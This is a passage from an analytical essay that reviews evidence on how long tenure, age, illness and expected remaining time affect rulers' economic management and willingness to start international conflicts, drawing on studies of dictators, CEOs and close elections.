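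Individual cases can mislead, though. Rulers who reach their twentieth year in power tend to have been luckier than average early on, because luck helped keep them there, and their later luck tends to be ordinary. Papaioannou and van Zanden chart incomes under Mobutu, Mugabe, Gaddafi and Houphouët-Boigny, and in all four cases incomes rise at first and then slump. Luck would produce some of that pattern even if none of the four rulers had changed. It can't be much by Easterly and Pennings's figures, because growth five percentage points above normal lowers a leader's yearly risk of losing office only from about 17% to 14%.

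The model also holds investment constant, so it may understate the harm of long rule by leaving out any that comes from scaring investors away. But it could overstate the harm because it lacks leader fixed effects. If bad economic managers are unusually good at clinging to power, survivor bias could produce the decline.

### Years in office or personal power?

Long-serving rulers often hold more personal power, and that power, rather than the length of their rule, could be what harms growth. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, separate the two. They compare democracies with personalist autocracies and with institutionalized ones, where a party, army or legislature limits the ruler. From 1961 to 2010, growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of growth a year makes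 a country 64% richer after fifty years than it would otherwise have been.

Those averages could arise because poor countries are more likely to have personalist rulers. Blattman and colleagues therefore compare each country with itself at other times. They also control for income in the previous four years, because regimes often change during a slump. They repeat the test with six measures of personalism. The middle column below gives the difference in income per person in the first year under a personalist rather than an institutionalized autocracy. The last column comes from a version of the test that also includes the leader's tenure.

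| How they measure personalism | Difference in income | Effect of one more year of tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler's hold on offices, and freedom from army and party limits | −0.99%* | +0.02% |
| Experts' classification of the regime | −0.64% | +0.01% |
| Ruler's ties to the security forces, party and military | +0.12% | +0.01% |
| Institutional limits on the executive | +0.06% | +0.02% |
| Weakness of courts and other legal checks | +0.23% | +0.02% |
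| Lack of other branches able to block policy | −0.86%* | +0.02% |

\* statistically significant

The growth penalty for personalist rule is significant on only two of the six measures of personalism. The measures are weakly correlated, mostly at around 0.2, and they differ even on whether Mao's China was personalist. The safest conclusion, which Blattman and colleagues stress, is that where autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, the personalist ones account for the gap, and institutionalized autocracies grow about as fast as democracies.

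The last column counts against the dictator effect. With the first measure, the plausible range for tenure runs from about −0.01 to +0.05 points a year, far from −0.13. The choice of countries is a more likely reason than personal power accounting for the harm that Papaioannou and van Zanden had attributed to time in office, because tenure's effect is just as close to zero with the measures of personalism that have no effect themselves. The dictator effect appeared in young states but not in old ones, and an average over the whole world could hide it. On present evidence it is a regional pattern, and we should not assume it applies to rulers everywhere.

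Blattman and colleagues also looked at what might be slowing growth. With the first measure, personalist regimes had less private investment and more riots. With the last, they had lower school enrolment, more child deaths and more civil war. They did not differ clearly on either measure in market reforms, openness to trade or bouts of high inflation. If rule by one person made economic policy rigid, these regimes should have had fewer reforms, although a count of reforms doesn't show whether they came when the country needed them. The lower private investment may even point to the opposite problem, too little stability for investors, because a ruler whom nobody can block can scrap any rule overnight.

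Elections give a cleaner test of whether new leaders change policy. *Electoral Turnovers*, by Marx, Pons and Rollet, uses presidential and parliamentary elections since 1945 to compare countries where incumbents narrowly lost with those where they narrowly won. New leaders changed policy more, and their countries performed better. This supports the idea that incumbents become rigid. However, a defeat usually replaces the ruling party as well as the leader, and most elected leaders have served only a few years when they lose.

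Economies may also do worse in the year a leader changes. In Blattman and colleagues' data, income per person is about 1% lower in such years. Kolstad (2021), in *What happens to growth when a long-term political leader leaves office?*, examined 37 countries whose rulers left after twenty years or more and found below-average growth in the year they left. The change of leader may not be the cause, since a revolt can both remove a ruler and hurt the economy, and a slump can lead to a ruler's removal.

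### How much do rulers affect growth?

All these studies assume that growth is evidence about the ruler. Jones and Olken's work on deaths in office supports this assumption for leaders in general, but judging a particular leader by growth is much harder. Easterly and Pennings tried this for about 650 leaders who had served at least three years since 1950. They could distinguish the leader's contribution to growth from zero for only about 45.

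The difficulty is that growth jumps around for reasons that have nothing to do with leaders. Easterly and Pennings work out how much of an unusual growth record to credit to the person in charge:

share to credit = L² / (L² + C²(1 − γ) + N²/T)

Here L is how much leaders' true contributions typically differ (about 1.5 points of growth a year), C is how much countries' own trends differ (about 1 point), N is the yearly noise (about 5 points) and T is the leader's years in office. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how well a country's own trend can be estimated from growth under its other leaders.

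Suppose a country has fifty years of data, and its economy grew 3 percentage points a year faster than the regional average under one leader and matched the average under the others. If that leader served 6 years, about a third of the 3 points is likely to be the leader's doing. At 20 years the share rises to 55%, because good and bad luck have had time to cancel out. At 33 years, if one other person governed for the remaining 17, the share is only 59%, because a longer rule leaves fewer years under other leaders for comparison. Paul Biya and Robert Mugabe each account for about two thirds of their country's data, so it is hard to say whether slow growth in those years came from the president or from other conditions in the country.

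The leader with the largest detectable positive effect was Seretse Khama of Botswana. The most clearly harmful was Raoul Cédras, who overthrew Haiti's first democratically elected president and brought on crippling foreign sanctions. Autocrats were no more common on the list than democratic leaders, because growth is noisier in autocracies, which hides their leaders' effects. We should therefore be wary of any argument about long rule that rests on a few famous dictators. A study of hundreds of leaders could still find an average effect of tenure, since luck largely cancels out across a group that large. Easterly and Pennings can't test for one, because their method assumes that each leader's contribution stays the same throughout their rule.

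Rizio and Skali tested whether autocrats affected economic growth in 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. If autocrats had no effect, 2.5% of them should look unusually good for growth by chance, and 2.5% unusually bad. They found 3.3% and 6.8%. Chance could explain the first figure but not the second. Growth under the apparently good autocrats was no faster than just before they took over, so they seem to have inherited their success, but growth fell when the bad ones took over.

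Autocracies in these data grew 0.9 percentage points a year more slowly than democracies. If geography or colonial history explains some of that gap, autocrats will look bad more often for reasons outside their control. Rizio and Skali also picked out these rulers for low growth in office, which partly explains why growth falls when they arrive. Still, if the fall is real, much of the damage begins when a bad ruler takes power and doesn't need decades to build up.

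### What happens to chief executives

Companies provide better evidence on rigidity, because researchers can follow their products and strategies year by year. Hambrick and Fukutomi (1991), in *The Seasons of a CEO's Tenure*, proposed that chief executives pass through five stages. They first carry out the task the board hired them for, then experiment, then settle on the approach that seems to work best. They then make smaller and smaller adjustments to it, and finally lose interest and stop adapting.

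According to the theory, executives learn the job quickly at first and then more slowly. Meanwhile, their power grows, their information comes from fewer sources, and subordinates filter more of it. They also become more attached to the ideas that brought them success. Performance should therefore rise and later fall.

Miller (1991), in *Stale in the Saddle*, tested part of this on Canadian companies. The longer the chief executive had served, the worse the company's strategy and organisation fitted its market, and a poor fit went with weaker results. Miller and Shamsie (2001), in *Learning Across the Life Cycle*, found that as their tenures went on, the heads of Hollywood's major studios experimented less with their films, and profits rose and then fell. Someone who has found what works has less need to experiment, so experimenting less isn't rigid in itself, but it becomes a problem when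 audiences change.

How soon that happens should depend on the industry. Henderson, Miller and Hambrick (2006), in *How Quickly Do CEOs Become Obsolete?*, compared 98 chief executives in branded foods, a fairly stable business, with 228 in computers. Food companies' performance improved steadily with the executive's tenure, and declined only under the few who stayed more than 10 to 15 years. Computer companies' performance was best at the start of the executive's tenure and fell from then on.

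A simple calculation shows how one process could produce both results. Suppose an executive can gain up to 10 points of performance by learning the job, and each year gains a fifth of what remains. Suppose also that market changes make the executive's ideas less useful, lowering performance by 0.3 points a year in a stable industry and 2.5 in a fast-moving one.

| Years in the job | Gain from learning | Net effect, stable industry | Net effect, fast-moving industry |
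|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | +1.7 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 6.7 | +5.2 | −5.8 |
| 10 | 8.9 | +5.9 | −16.1 |
| 20 | 9.9 | +3.9 | −40.1 |

In the stable industry, performance peaks in about year 9. In the other industry, ideas go out of date faster than the executive can learn, even in the first year. The gains from learning eventually run out in both industries, but outdated ideas keep hurting performance for as long as the executive holds on to them.

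Newer studies differ on what goes wrong. Luo, Kanuri and Andrews (2014), in *How Does CEO Tenure Matter?*, followed 356 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Relations with employees kept improving as the chief executive's tenure lengthened, but relations with customers improved and then got worse, which fits the idea that executives come to rely on people inside the company and lose touch with the market. Graf-Vlachy, Bundy and Hambrick (2020), in *Effects of an Advancing Tenure on CEO Cognitive Complexity*, inferred the complexity of executives' thinking from how they spoke on calls with investors. Their thinking became more complex over their tenure, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that it narrows. Long-serving executives may understand their business in increasing detail and still be wrong about where it is going.

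Some differences between countries and companies suggest that rulers should become more rigid than executives. A board can dismiss a chief executive whose strategy has failed, so few stay long enough to do the most damage. Chief executives also learn of failure quickly from sales figures and the share price, while rulers depend more on statistics that their own officials produce. Easterly and Pennings cite research using satellite images of night-time lights, which finds that autocracies systematically overstate their growth. Customers can also switch to a rival firm within a day, far more easily than most citizens can move to another country.

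In other ways, the comparison may exaggerate the danger. Most governments do not face a market that changes as fast as the computer market did, and a ruler can hand economic policy to a new minister without leaving office, as Franco did in 1957. Chief executives rarely serve more than twenty years, so these studies can't show what happens in a fourth or fifth decade in power.

An executive's ideas can go out of date at 45 as easily as at 75, because the cause is change in the market, not ageing. An unageing ruler who never revised the ideas that first brought success would fall further behind each year, and faster technological change would speed this up. One who kept learning, or let other people decide matters they understood better, might not fall behind.

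## Whether old or long-serving rulers make more reckless decisions

A ruler who clings to old ideas may do too little, but rulers can also do too much, for example by starting a war that a more careful person would have avoided. Old or long-serving rulers might do this more often because age has impaired their judgment, or because power has changed their personality and they no longer believe they can fail. They might also judge risks as well as ever but care less about them, because they would no longer lose their position if they failed.

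A ruler who is too secure to care about the country's losses can take reckless risks without misjudging them. Invading a neighbour, for example, can be worthwhile for a ruler who would stay in power even after losing, despite being a bad bet for the country. An unageing ruler would avoid any effect of old age on judgment, but could still become overconfident or too secure.

Recklessness is hard to measure because the outcome of a war doesn't reliably show whether the ruler was careful. Most researchers count militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These counts show how often rulers took such risks, but not whether the risks were foolish.

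### Do older leaders start more conflicts?

In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005) examined more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. In general, older leaders were more likely to start disputes and to escalate them. The effect of age was largest in regimes between democracy and dictatorship. In personalist regimes, the relative risk of conflict instead fell as the ruler got older.

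This pattern could arise even if age made leaders more peaceful. In the interview *Book Talk*, Trager (2021) points out that voters may trust an older person more when the outlook is uncertain, and gives the example of Winston Churchill, whom Britain turned to after the Second World War had begun. The general problem is real, but Churchill is an awkward example because he was 65 when he took over and Neville Chamberlain, whom he replaced, was 71.

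Suppose a younger leader has a 40% chance of getting into a conflict in dangerous times and a 10% chance in quiet times, and an older leader has half that chance in each. Suppose also that dangerous and quiet periods are equally common, and that voters choose the older candidate in 80% of the dangerous ones but only 20% of the quiet ones. Conflict then breaks out under 17% of older leaders and 16% of younger ones. A simple comparison would make older leaders look slightly more warlike, even though they are half as likely as younger leaders to get into a conflict under the same conditions.

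Trager, Andrew Bertoli and Allan Dafoe tried to remove this problem in *Leader age and international conflict* by looking at close elections between candidates of very different ages. Countries where the older candidate barely won were much less likely to engage in military conflict than countries where the younger one barely won. In the 2021 interview, Trager said the younger leaders in their sample were twice as likely to get into some form of international conflict.

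A twofold difference can easily arise by chance in a small sample, and few close elections pit a young candidate against an old one. Suppose the older candidate won half of 60 such elections and every winner had the same 30% risk of conflict. The conflict rate would still be at least twice as high among younger winners as among older ones about 6% of the time. *No, I don’t believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that* (2020) shows how far this method can go wrong. It rejects a published claim that winning a close election makes US governors live 5 to 10 years longer, even though the result was statistically significant.

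The younger candidate may also be more likely to come from the party that was out of power. *Is There a War Party?* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2019), an earlier study of close presidential elections, found that winners from challenger parties were much more likely to start military disputes, particularly in their first year. Foreign rivals also test new leaders to see whether they will fight, and Binghamton University's *Turnover test* describes how such tests can lead to a crisis. So part of the apparent effect of youth may come from being new to office.

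Even with these doubts, the close-election result is better evidence of how age affects democratic leaders than the broad correlation, because it deals with the most obvious source of bias. The two studies also measured somewhat different things, but that doesn't explain why they disagree. Horowitz and colleagues looked at who started and escalated disputes, whereas the close-election study looked at whether a country got into any conflict, including those that others started. According to a study by Bak and Palmer, summarised by Calin and Prins (2015) in *The Sources of Presidential Foreign Policy Decision Making*, a 70-year-old leader is 26% more likely to be the target of a dispute than a 40-year-old, so counting disputes that others started should have made older leaders look worse.

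### Does the result apply to autocrats?

Bertoli and his co-authors consider their sample fairly representative of democracies. The result might not carry over to autocrats, because no voters can punish them for a failed war and they may have come to power by force.

The closest evidence is the reversal that Horowitz and colleagues found in personalist regimes. Voters don't choose the ruler in these regimes, so the reversal can't be explained by voters choosing older rulers in dangerous times. This gives some support to the idea that age makes autocrats less aggressive as well. But an old personalist ruler has usually been in power for a long time, and a young one has often just taken over, so this result also doesn't separate the effect of age from that of tenure.

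Rebel leaders face no elections either. *Rebel Leader Age and the Outcomes of Civil Wars* (Silverman, Acosta and Huang, 2023) covers leaders of rebel organisations in civil wars from 1980 to 2011. Young leaders were the most likely to suffer military defeat and to use terrorist attacks. Middle-aged leaders were the most likely to win, and elderly leaders were the most likely to reach a negotiated settlement. These results held when the researchers accounted for the leader's experience and the length of the war. But rebel leaders aren't chosen at random, and a movement that wants peace may pick an older leader to negotiate it.

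Old dictators also face fewer rebellions, perhaps because their opponents are waiting for them to die. This explanation fits Magni Berton and Panel's finding that age has no such effect in democracies. Greater caution among old dictators is probably not the reason.

On balance, the evidence suggests that younger leaders are more aggressive, though it is much weaker for autocrats than for democratic leaders. It gives little reason to think that old age in itself makes rulers start more wars.

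### How security removes caution

Tenure may have a different effect from age. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) applies Melnick and colleagues' learning model to foreign policy. In this model, supporters grow more loyal over a leader's tenure, so they become more likely to keep the leader even after a foreign policy disaster.

In the model, a leader starts a dispute only if

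personal value of the dispute ≥ value of office × (chance of keeping office without it − chance of keeping office with it)

A dispute makes both triumph and humiliation more likely, and supporters judge the leader on the result. The effect on the leader's chances of staying in power depends on how secure the leader already was.

The table uses illustrative numbers and assumes that a dispute doubles the variance of what supporters receive without changing the average. The margin of safety is how much better off supporters expect to be with this leader than with a replacement, measured in standard deviations of ordinary good and bad luck.

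| Leader's margin of safety | Chance of keeping office without a dispute | Chance of keeping office with a dispute | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 24% | +8 |
| 1 | 84% | 76% | −8 |
| 2 | 98% | 92% | −6 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98% | −2 |

The leader in the top row will probably fall anyway, so a gamble can only help. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. A leader with a margin of 1 has much more to lose and will avoid disputes unless the prize is large. In the bottom row, a dispute does the leader almost no harm. Suppose all four leaders would accept a loss of 3 points for the satisfaction of humiliating a neighbour. Those with margins of 1 and 2 would hold back, and the one with a margin of 3 would go ahead, though no more aggressive or deluded than the others.

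Anthony Eden became Britain's prime minister in 1955. The next year, Britain joined France and Israel in trying to take back control of the Suez Canal, and Eden resigned in the wake of the crisis. Saddam Hussein had been in power for a decade when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. A US-led coalition drove his army out, but his core supporters stayed loyal and crushed the uprisings that followed.

The model also implies that long-serving autocrats put less effort into the disputes they enter, even though they might start more of them. Money spent on the army can't go on private goods, which buy more loyalty the longer the leader has been in power. Valenzuela Correa and Smith don't test this prediction.

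They did test whether autocrats start more disputes as their tenure grows, using monthly data on leaders in 178 countries from 1840 to 2014. The table shows the chance of starting a dispute implied by their estimates, relative to the chance on taking office, which is set to 1.

| Years in office | Autocrat starts a dispute | Autocrat starts a violent dispute | Democratic leader starts a dispute | Democratic leader starts a violent dispute |
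|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.3 | – | – |
| 30 | 0.7 | 0.8 | – | – |

Autocrats and democratic leaders start disputes at similar rates when they are new to office, but the rates then diverge. The trend for autocrats is still statistically significant with country and year fixed effects. With those controls, an autocrat in year ten is about 0.3 percentage points more likely to start a dispute in any month than a new one, which amounts to roughly one extra dispute every 28 years.

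The later rows are much less certain than the earlier ones, because few rulers last that long and the estimates depend on fitting a smooth curve through all the years. But the shape agrees with Bak (2020). *Autocratic political cycle and international conflict* found that autocrats start crises more and more often during their early years in power, then somewhat less often. Bak attributes the rise to the ruler's growing control at home, and the later fall to the loss of power as a succession approaches. If that is right, an unageing autocrat whose succession never approached might keep starting crises at the peak rate.

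Neither the main test nor its variants use leader fixed effects, so some of the rise could be survivor bias if aggressive rulers are better at staying in power. The main test also leaves out the leader's age, which could explain part of the fall after year ten if age makes rulers more peaceful.

### Are insecure leaders more peaceful?

If long-serving autocrats are more aggressive because they are secure in office, leaders who are likely to lose office should start fewer conflicts, however long they have served. The older "diversionary war" theory predicts the opposite: leaders in trouble at home start conflicts abroad so that people will rally behind them.

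Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity*, tested both ideas on 1,505 leaders in 162 countries from 1919 to 1992. A leader's risk of losing office affects the decision to start a crisis, and the crisis in turn affects that risk, so they estimated the two relationships together, using a two-stage method that replaces the actual events with predicted risks.

Leaders at higher risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis. A higher risk of a crisis also made leaders more likely to lose office, so insecure leaders had good reason to be careful. Chiozza and Goemans suggest that democracies start fewer crises overall because their leaders are easier to remove.

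Higher economic activity made leaders safer, and so more likely to start a crisis, but it also made a crisis less likely in other ways. The study looks at each country separately, so it can't account for the strength of a hostile neighbour or whether the two countries share a border.

The same logic applies to term limits. *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2015) uses a theoretical model to show that fear of losing office can discourage democratic leaders from war, but only if they can stand for election again, which a president in a final term cannot do.

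Time in office may also teach leaders to avoid trouble. Potter (2007), in *Does Experience Matter?*, found that the longer a president's administration had been in office, the less likely the United States was to be in an international crisis. Calin and Prins report that the pattern did not hold for Israel or the United Kingdom. They also found that US presidents who had already held executive posts, such as governor or vice president, got into fewer disputes. Such learning could help explain why democratic leaders in the table become less likely to start disputes. Autocrats presumably learn too, but their growing security seems to outweigh this learning for at least the first ten years or so.

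### What ageing does to judgment

Thinking speed, working memory and skill at solving unfamiliar problems tend to decline gradually from early adulthood, while vocabulary and general knowledge usually hold up or improve into the sixties. An old ruler may therefore be at a disadvantage in a fast-moving, unprecedented crisis, but not when dealing with a familiar rival over several months.

Older people also tend to control their emotions better. Silverman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read about three social disputes and said how each might develop. Judges rated elderly people's answers above middle-aged people's on almost every measure, including seeing the dispute from other points of view and finding a compromise. These skills are useful for avoiding war, but the participants were ordinary people with no stake in the disputes, and a ruler who understands an enemy's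 point of view may still want to destroy him.

Testosterone may partly explain why young men are more aggressive. Silverman and colleagues note that its level in men peaks in the mid-twenties and then falls by about 1% a year, which would make it about a third lower at 65 than at 25. They link higher levels to impulsiveness and to aggression when a man is challenged. But the link with aggression is probably weak. Geniole and colleagues (2020) combined the results of many studies and found a correlation of only about 0.05 between people's usual testosterone level and their aggression.

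An unageing ruler would keep the fast thinking of youth, but might also keep some of its aggression. They could still develop the emotional control of old age if it comes from experience, but might never do so if it comes from knowing that little time is left.

Disease is a much greater danger to judgment than normal ageing. Manly and colleagues (2022) estimated that 3% of Americans aged 65 to 69 have dementia, compared with 35% of those aged 90 or over. Most rulers are younger than that, and they are better educated and get better medical care than most people. But voters or a party can eventually replace an elected leader who has dementia, while an autocrat may stay in power until he dies. Officials who owe their jobs to him also have a strong reason to hide his condition.

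Byun and Carson (2023), in *More than a Number*, argue that a leader's age in years matters less to other governments than how old the leader seems in person. Foreign leaders harshly judge counterparts who show signs of senility at meetings. An old ruler could therefore get into more trouble abroad because others treat him differently, even if his decisions are no more reckless.

### Sick leaders

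Serious illness in office is common. *Health-impaired world leaders raise nuclear war fears, study suggests* (2025) describes a University of Otago study of 51 dead leaders of the nine nuclear-armed states. Eight of them died of chronic disease while in office, five from heart attacks or strokes. Many had several serious conditions while in power, and these included dementia.

The study probably overestimates how common illness is among leaders because it covers only those who have died, which excludes any who retired in good health and are still alive. It also shows only that leaders were ill, not that illness made their decisions worse.

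Most of the evidence about the effect on decisions comes from case studies. Jerrold Post and Robert Robins, in *When Illness Strikes the Leader* (1993), describe how a sick ruler and his inner circle can become each other's captives, because the circle needs him in order to keep its power and he needs the circle to hide how ill he is. The Shah of Iran learned in 1974 that he had cancer and kept it secret from the public until after the 1979 revolution overthrew him.

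David Owen, a doctor who became Britain's foreign secretary, examines Eden's health in *In Sickness and in Power* (2008). Surgeons damaged Eden's bile duct in 1953, which left him with recurring fevers. During the Suez Crisis he was taking a drug that combined an amphetamine with a sedative, and Owen thinks this affected his judgment. It may have, but the French and Israeli governments joined the same invasion, so Eden's illness can't fully explain it.

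Rose McDermott, who also co-wrote the 2005 study of leaders' ages, discusses Woodrow Wilson in *Presidential Leadership, Illness, and Decision Making* (2008). Wilson had a severe stroke in October 1919, while he was trying to get the Senate to approve US membership of the League of Nations. He refused to compromise and the Senate rejected the treaty, but he had been stubborn long before the stroke. His wife and doctor hid his condition for months while much government business waited, so illness can make a leader passive as well as reckless.

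Authors tend to choose cases like these because something went badly wrong. Suppose that 30 of 100 leaders are seriously ill, and that 20% of leaders preside over a disaster, whether they are ill or not. An author could then write about six ill leaders who presided over disasters, even though illness didn't make disaster more likely. To see that, a reader would also need to know about the 24 ill leaders who had no disaster and the 14 healthy leaders who did. Case studies can show that illness may affect a decision, but not how often it does or whether ill leaders take more risks on average.

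### Hubris syndrome

In *Hubris syndrome: An acquired personality disorder?* (2009), Owen and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that power itself can cause a disorder, hubris syndrome. They say it develops in people who have held great power for years, usually with much success and few constraints, and normally fades once they lose power. Ordinary personality disorders, by contrast, appear by early adulthood and tend to last.

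They list 14 symptoms, many of them borrowed from existing personality disorders. A leader must show at least three, including at least one of five that they consider unique to the syndrome:

- identifying oneself with the nation
- using the royal "we"
- believing that history or God will vindicate one's actions
- being restless, reckless and impulsive
- letting a sense of moral rightness override questions of practicality, cost and outcome

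They applied this list to US presidents and British prime ministers from the previous hundred years. They concluded that one president, George W. Bush, and four prime ministers had developed the syndrome: David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair.

This doesn't show that long tenure is the cause. Thatcher and Blair each served for at least ten years, but Chamberlain served for only three, and Franklin Roosevelt did not qualify despite 12 years as president. All of these leaders governed democracies, so the cases also can't show what happens to someone who faces almost no constraints, the situation in which the theory predicts the most trouble.

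The definition is also partly circular. One of the 14 symptoms is incompetence that results from excessive self-confidence, so a leader's failed war can count towards the diagnosis, and the diagnosis can then seem to explain the failure. An equally arrogant leader whose gamble paid off would be less likely to qualify.

Owen and Davidson also relied largely on biographies and other people's accounts, not on clinical examinations. Such accounts are open to hindsight and political bias, and Owen had led a party that opposed Thatcher. In 1964, more than a thousand American psychiatrists who had never examined the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater told a magazine that he was psychologically unfit for office. Goldwater sued successfully, and the American Psychiatric Association later declared it unethical for its members to diagnose public figures they had not examined.

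Hubris syndrome is not a recognised psychiatric diagnosis. A convincing test of it would need raters to score a leader's behaviour year by year without knowing how the leader's decisions turned out. The experiments on advice-taking give better support to the narrower claim that power makes people overconfident, but they don't show a lasting change in personality.

### The winner effect

In many animal species, an individual that has won a fight is more likely to win the next one, which biologists call the winner effect. *The Winner Effect* (2012), by the neuropsychologist Ian Robertson, argues that success and power also change the human brain in ways that make people more confident and more willing to take risks. If that happens to rulers, a long run of victories could make them steadily more reckless.

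Animals that win often may have been stronger to begin with, rather than changed by winning. Suppose half of a group of animals win 70% of their fights and the other half win 30%. An animal picked at random has a 50% chance of winning its first fight, but one that has just won has a 58% chance of winning again, because it is probably one of the stronger animals. Researchers control for this by arranging the first fight, for instance by giving some animals a much weaker opponent. Even then, winning makes animals of many species more likely to win again.

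The evidence is weaker in people. Geniole and colleagues (2017) combined studies of human competitions and found that testosterone rose more in winners than in losers. The average difference was small, but larger in real contests such as sports matches than in laboratory games. These studies measured hormones soon after a contest, so they can't show whether the changes build up over years of success.

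Winning can also make a ruler bolder by leading him to expect to win again. Russia won quickly in Georgia in 2008 and took Crimea in 2014 with almost no fighting, and Putin may have concluded that Ukraine would also fall quickly. Any rise in hormones from those victories would have faded long before the 2022 invasion, but a mistaken belief could last as long as nobody around him was willing to challenge it.

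## How expected remaining time shapes conduct, and what changes without ageing

Even a ruler whose judgment and personality never change may govern differently when they have little time left. A ruler of 45 who allows a new port can hope to collect customs duties from it for thirty years, while one of 80 may not live to see it open. If old rulers govern badly mainly because they have little time left, a ruler who didn't age would have much less reason to govern badly.

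### Why a ruler might let a country prosper

Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) compares rulers to bandits. Roving bandits take whatever they find and move on, so people have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. A stationary bandit settles in one place, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share as tax. This ruler gains when the taxpayers get richer, so they have a reason to keep the peace and provide public goods. But a ruler who expects to leave soon gains by confiscating any asset worth more today than the tax it would yield over the rest of their rule.

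Suppose a ruler could seize a factory and sell it for $100 million, or leave it alone and collect $9 million a year in tax. Ignoring interest, leaving it alone earns more only if the ruler expects to stay for more than about 11 years.

The same reasoning applies to tax rates. The economist Bryan Caplan explains in *Lecture 7*, a set of notes on dictatorship, that a ruler who will rule for a long time does best to take a smaller share of output so that the economy grows faster. Suppose an economy starts out producing 100 units a year, and grows by 4% a year if the ruler takes 20% of output but shrinks by 2% a year if the ruler takes 40%. After ten years, the high tax has raised 366 units and the low tax only 240. The low tax's total revenue overtakes the high tax's in year 24, and after thirty years it is 1,122 units against 909.

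This assumes that the ruler wants revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power instead. It adds that a ruler with a lot at stake may oppose liberalisation more fiercely, fearing that a richer and freer society would overthrow them. Caplan notes that dictators can also get richer by conquering a neighbour. And because they command a whole nation's resources, they can indulge very wasteful whims, such as bizarre social experiments or the mass murder of useful subjects. More time in power would give such a ruler more opportunities to do harm.

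Olson's argument is hard to test directly because nobody can observe how long a ruler expects to last. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) describes two attempts to get around this. In one, Christopher Clague and colleagues used an autocrat's years in power so far as a proxy for the years he expected to have left, and argued that long-serving autocrats are likely to achieve better outcomes. But time served is a poor guide to time remaining. Paul Biya, for example, has served for nearly 44 years and can't have many left.

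Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol studied hereditary rulers, who have a reason to care what happens after their death because a relative will inherit the country. They found that economies grew faster under these rulers, but only where other institutions placed few constraints on them. This fits Olson's argument, although only 6.4% of the leaders in their data were hereditary, and a dynasty may also help growth by preventing fights over the succession. If the argument is right, stopping ageing would change a king's incentives less than those of a dictator with no heir.

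### Growth under ageing dictators

Jong-A-Pin and Mierau turn the argument into a model in which a dictator, who may die or lose power in any year, must spread the economy's resources over the reign. If either risk rises, the dictator has less reason to leave resources for later, and growth slows. Data on dictators from 116 countries supported the model. The results held when they took the dictators' tenure into account, changed the definition of dictatorship and controlled for many other causes of growth.

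Their test includes country, year and dictator fixed effects, so it can't detect a straight-line effect of age. Suppose two dictators rule through the same decade, one ageing from 45 to 55 and the other from 65 to 75. The test can detect only whether growth slows more under the older dictator.

The theory predicts that growth slows more as an older dictator ages than as a younger one does, because the risk of death rises faster at older ages. For American men, the yearly risk rises by about half a percentage point between 45 and 55, and by about two points between 65 and 75. If each extra point of risk reduced growth by half a point, growth would slow by 0.25 points under the younger dictator and by 1 point under the older one. The test would detect the 0.75-point difference. Any single figure for the growth lost per year of age would still depend on the assumed shape of the curve relating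 age to growth.

In old age, a ruler's time horizon shortens faster, dementia and other serious illnesses become much more common, and officials may neglect their work to prepare for a fight over the succession. Stopping ageing would remove all three problems.

Ageing dictators probably slow growth somewhat, but the evidence isn't strong. Jones and Olken found that a leader's age did not predict how growth changed after his death, which gives some reason for doubt, though their sample was small. In Jong-A-Pin and Mierau's model, a ruler who doesn't age but expects a coup next year has as much reason to loot as one who is dying.

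### Planning ahead without caring about the public

A ruler can plan decades ahead without caring much about the public. Defenders of autocracy often argue that leaders who don't face elections can make decisions that cause hardship now but are good for everyone in the long run. Economists call this the Lee thesis, after Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for decades while it grew rich.

Economic growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, with both more miracles and more disasters. Millemaci and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that some autocrats care about their people while others only want to enrich themselves. The second is that nearly all autocrats are selfish, but some happen to benefit from growth. If the first explanation is right, the best autocracies should do unusually well on health and education as well as growth.

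Millemaci and colleagues built a score for "long-term benevolence" using data on more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019. They combined the priority that governments gave to health, education and other public goods with several signs of a commitment to good decision-making. The score is the variation that these indicators share. In the 2010s, Norway, Japan and Singapore scored high, while Syria and Venezuela scored low.

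Democracies scored higher by more than 0.85 standard deviations in every decade, even after adjusting for other differences between countries, and by more than one standard deviation in four of the six decades. Autocracies had a surplus of growth miracles but no surplus of very high scores. For any given score, the share of democracies that reach it is at least as large as the share of autocracies. Millemaci and colleagues conclude that fast growth under autocrats probably comes mostly from self-interest, as Olson's argument implies.

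The score measures results, not intentions, so a government that cares about its people but is poor or incompetent could score badly. Countries with caring governments may also be more likely to become democracies. To address this, Millemaci and colleagues used differences in irrigation and in historical exposure to the Eastern and Western Churches, which may have influenced whether countries became democratic. But both could also have affected education in other ways, and Millemaci and colleagues say these results come with caveats.

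The study compares types of government, not rulers with long and short time horizons, so it doesn't test whether an autocrat with more time would do better. Still, it suggests we shouldn't expect a longer horizon to make a ruler kind. A ruler who expected to rule for 200 years would have good reason to pay for schools if the economy needed educated workers, but might not pay for them otherwise.

### Opponents who can wait

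A ruler's remaining time also affects what other people do. In the study that describes how military regimes choose their leaders, Magni Berton and Panel also test whether opponents hold off from rebelling against old dictators because they can wait for them to die. The study covers 149 countries from 1946 to 2001, where 171 internal conflicts over control of the government broke out with at least 25 battle deaths each.

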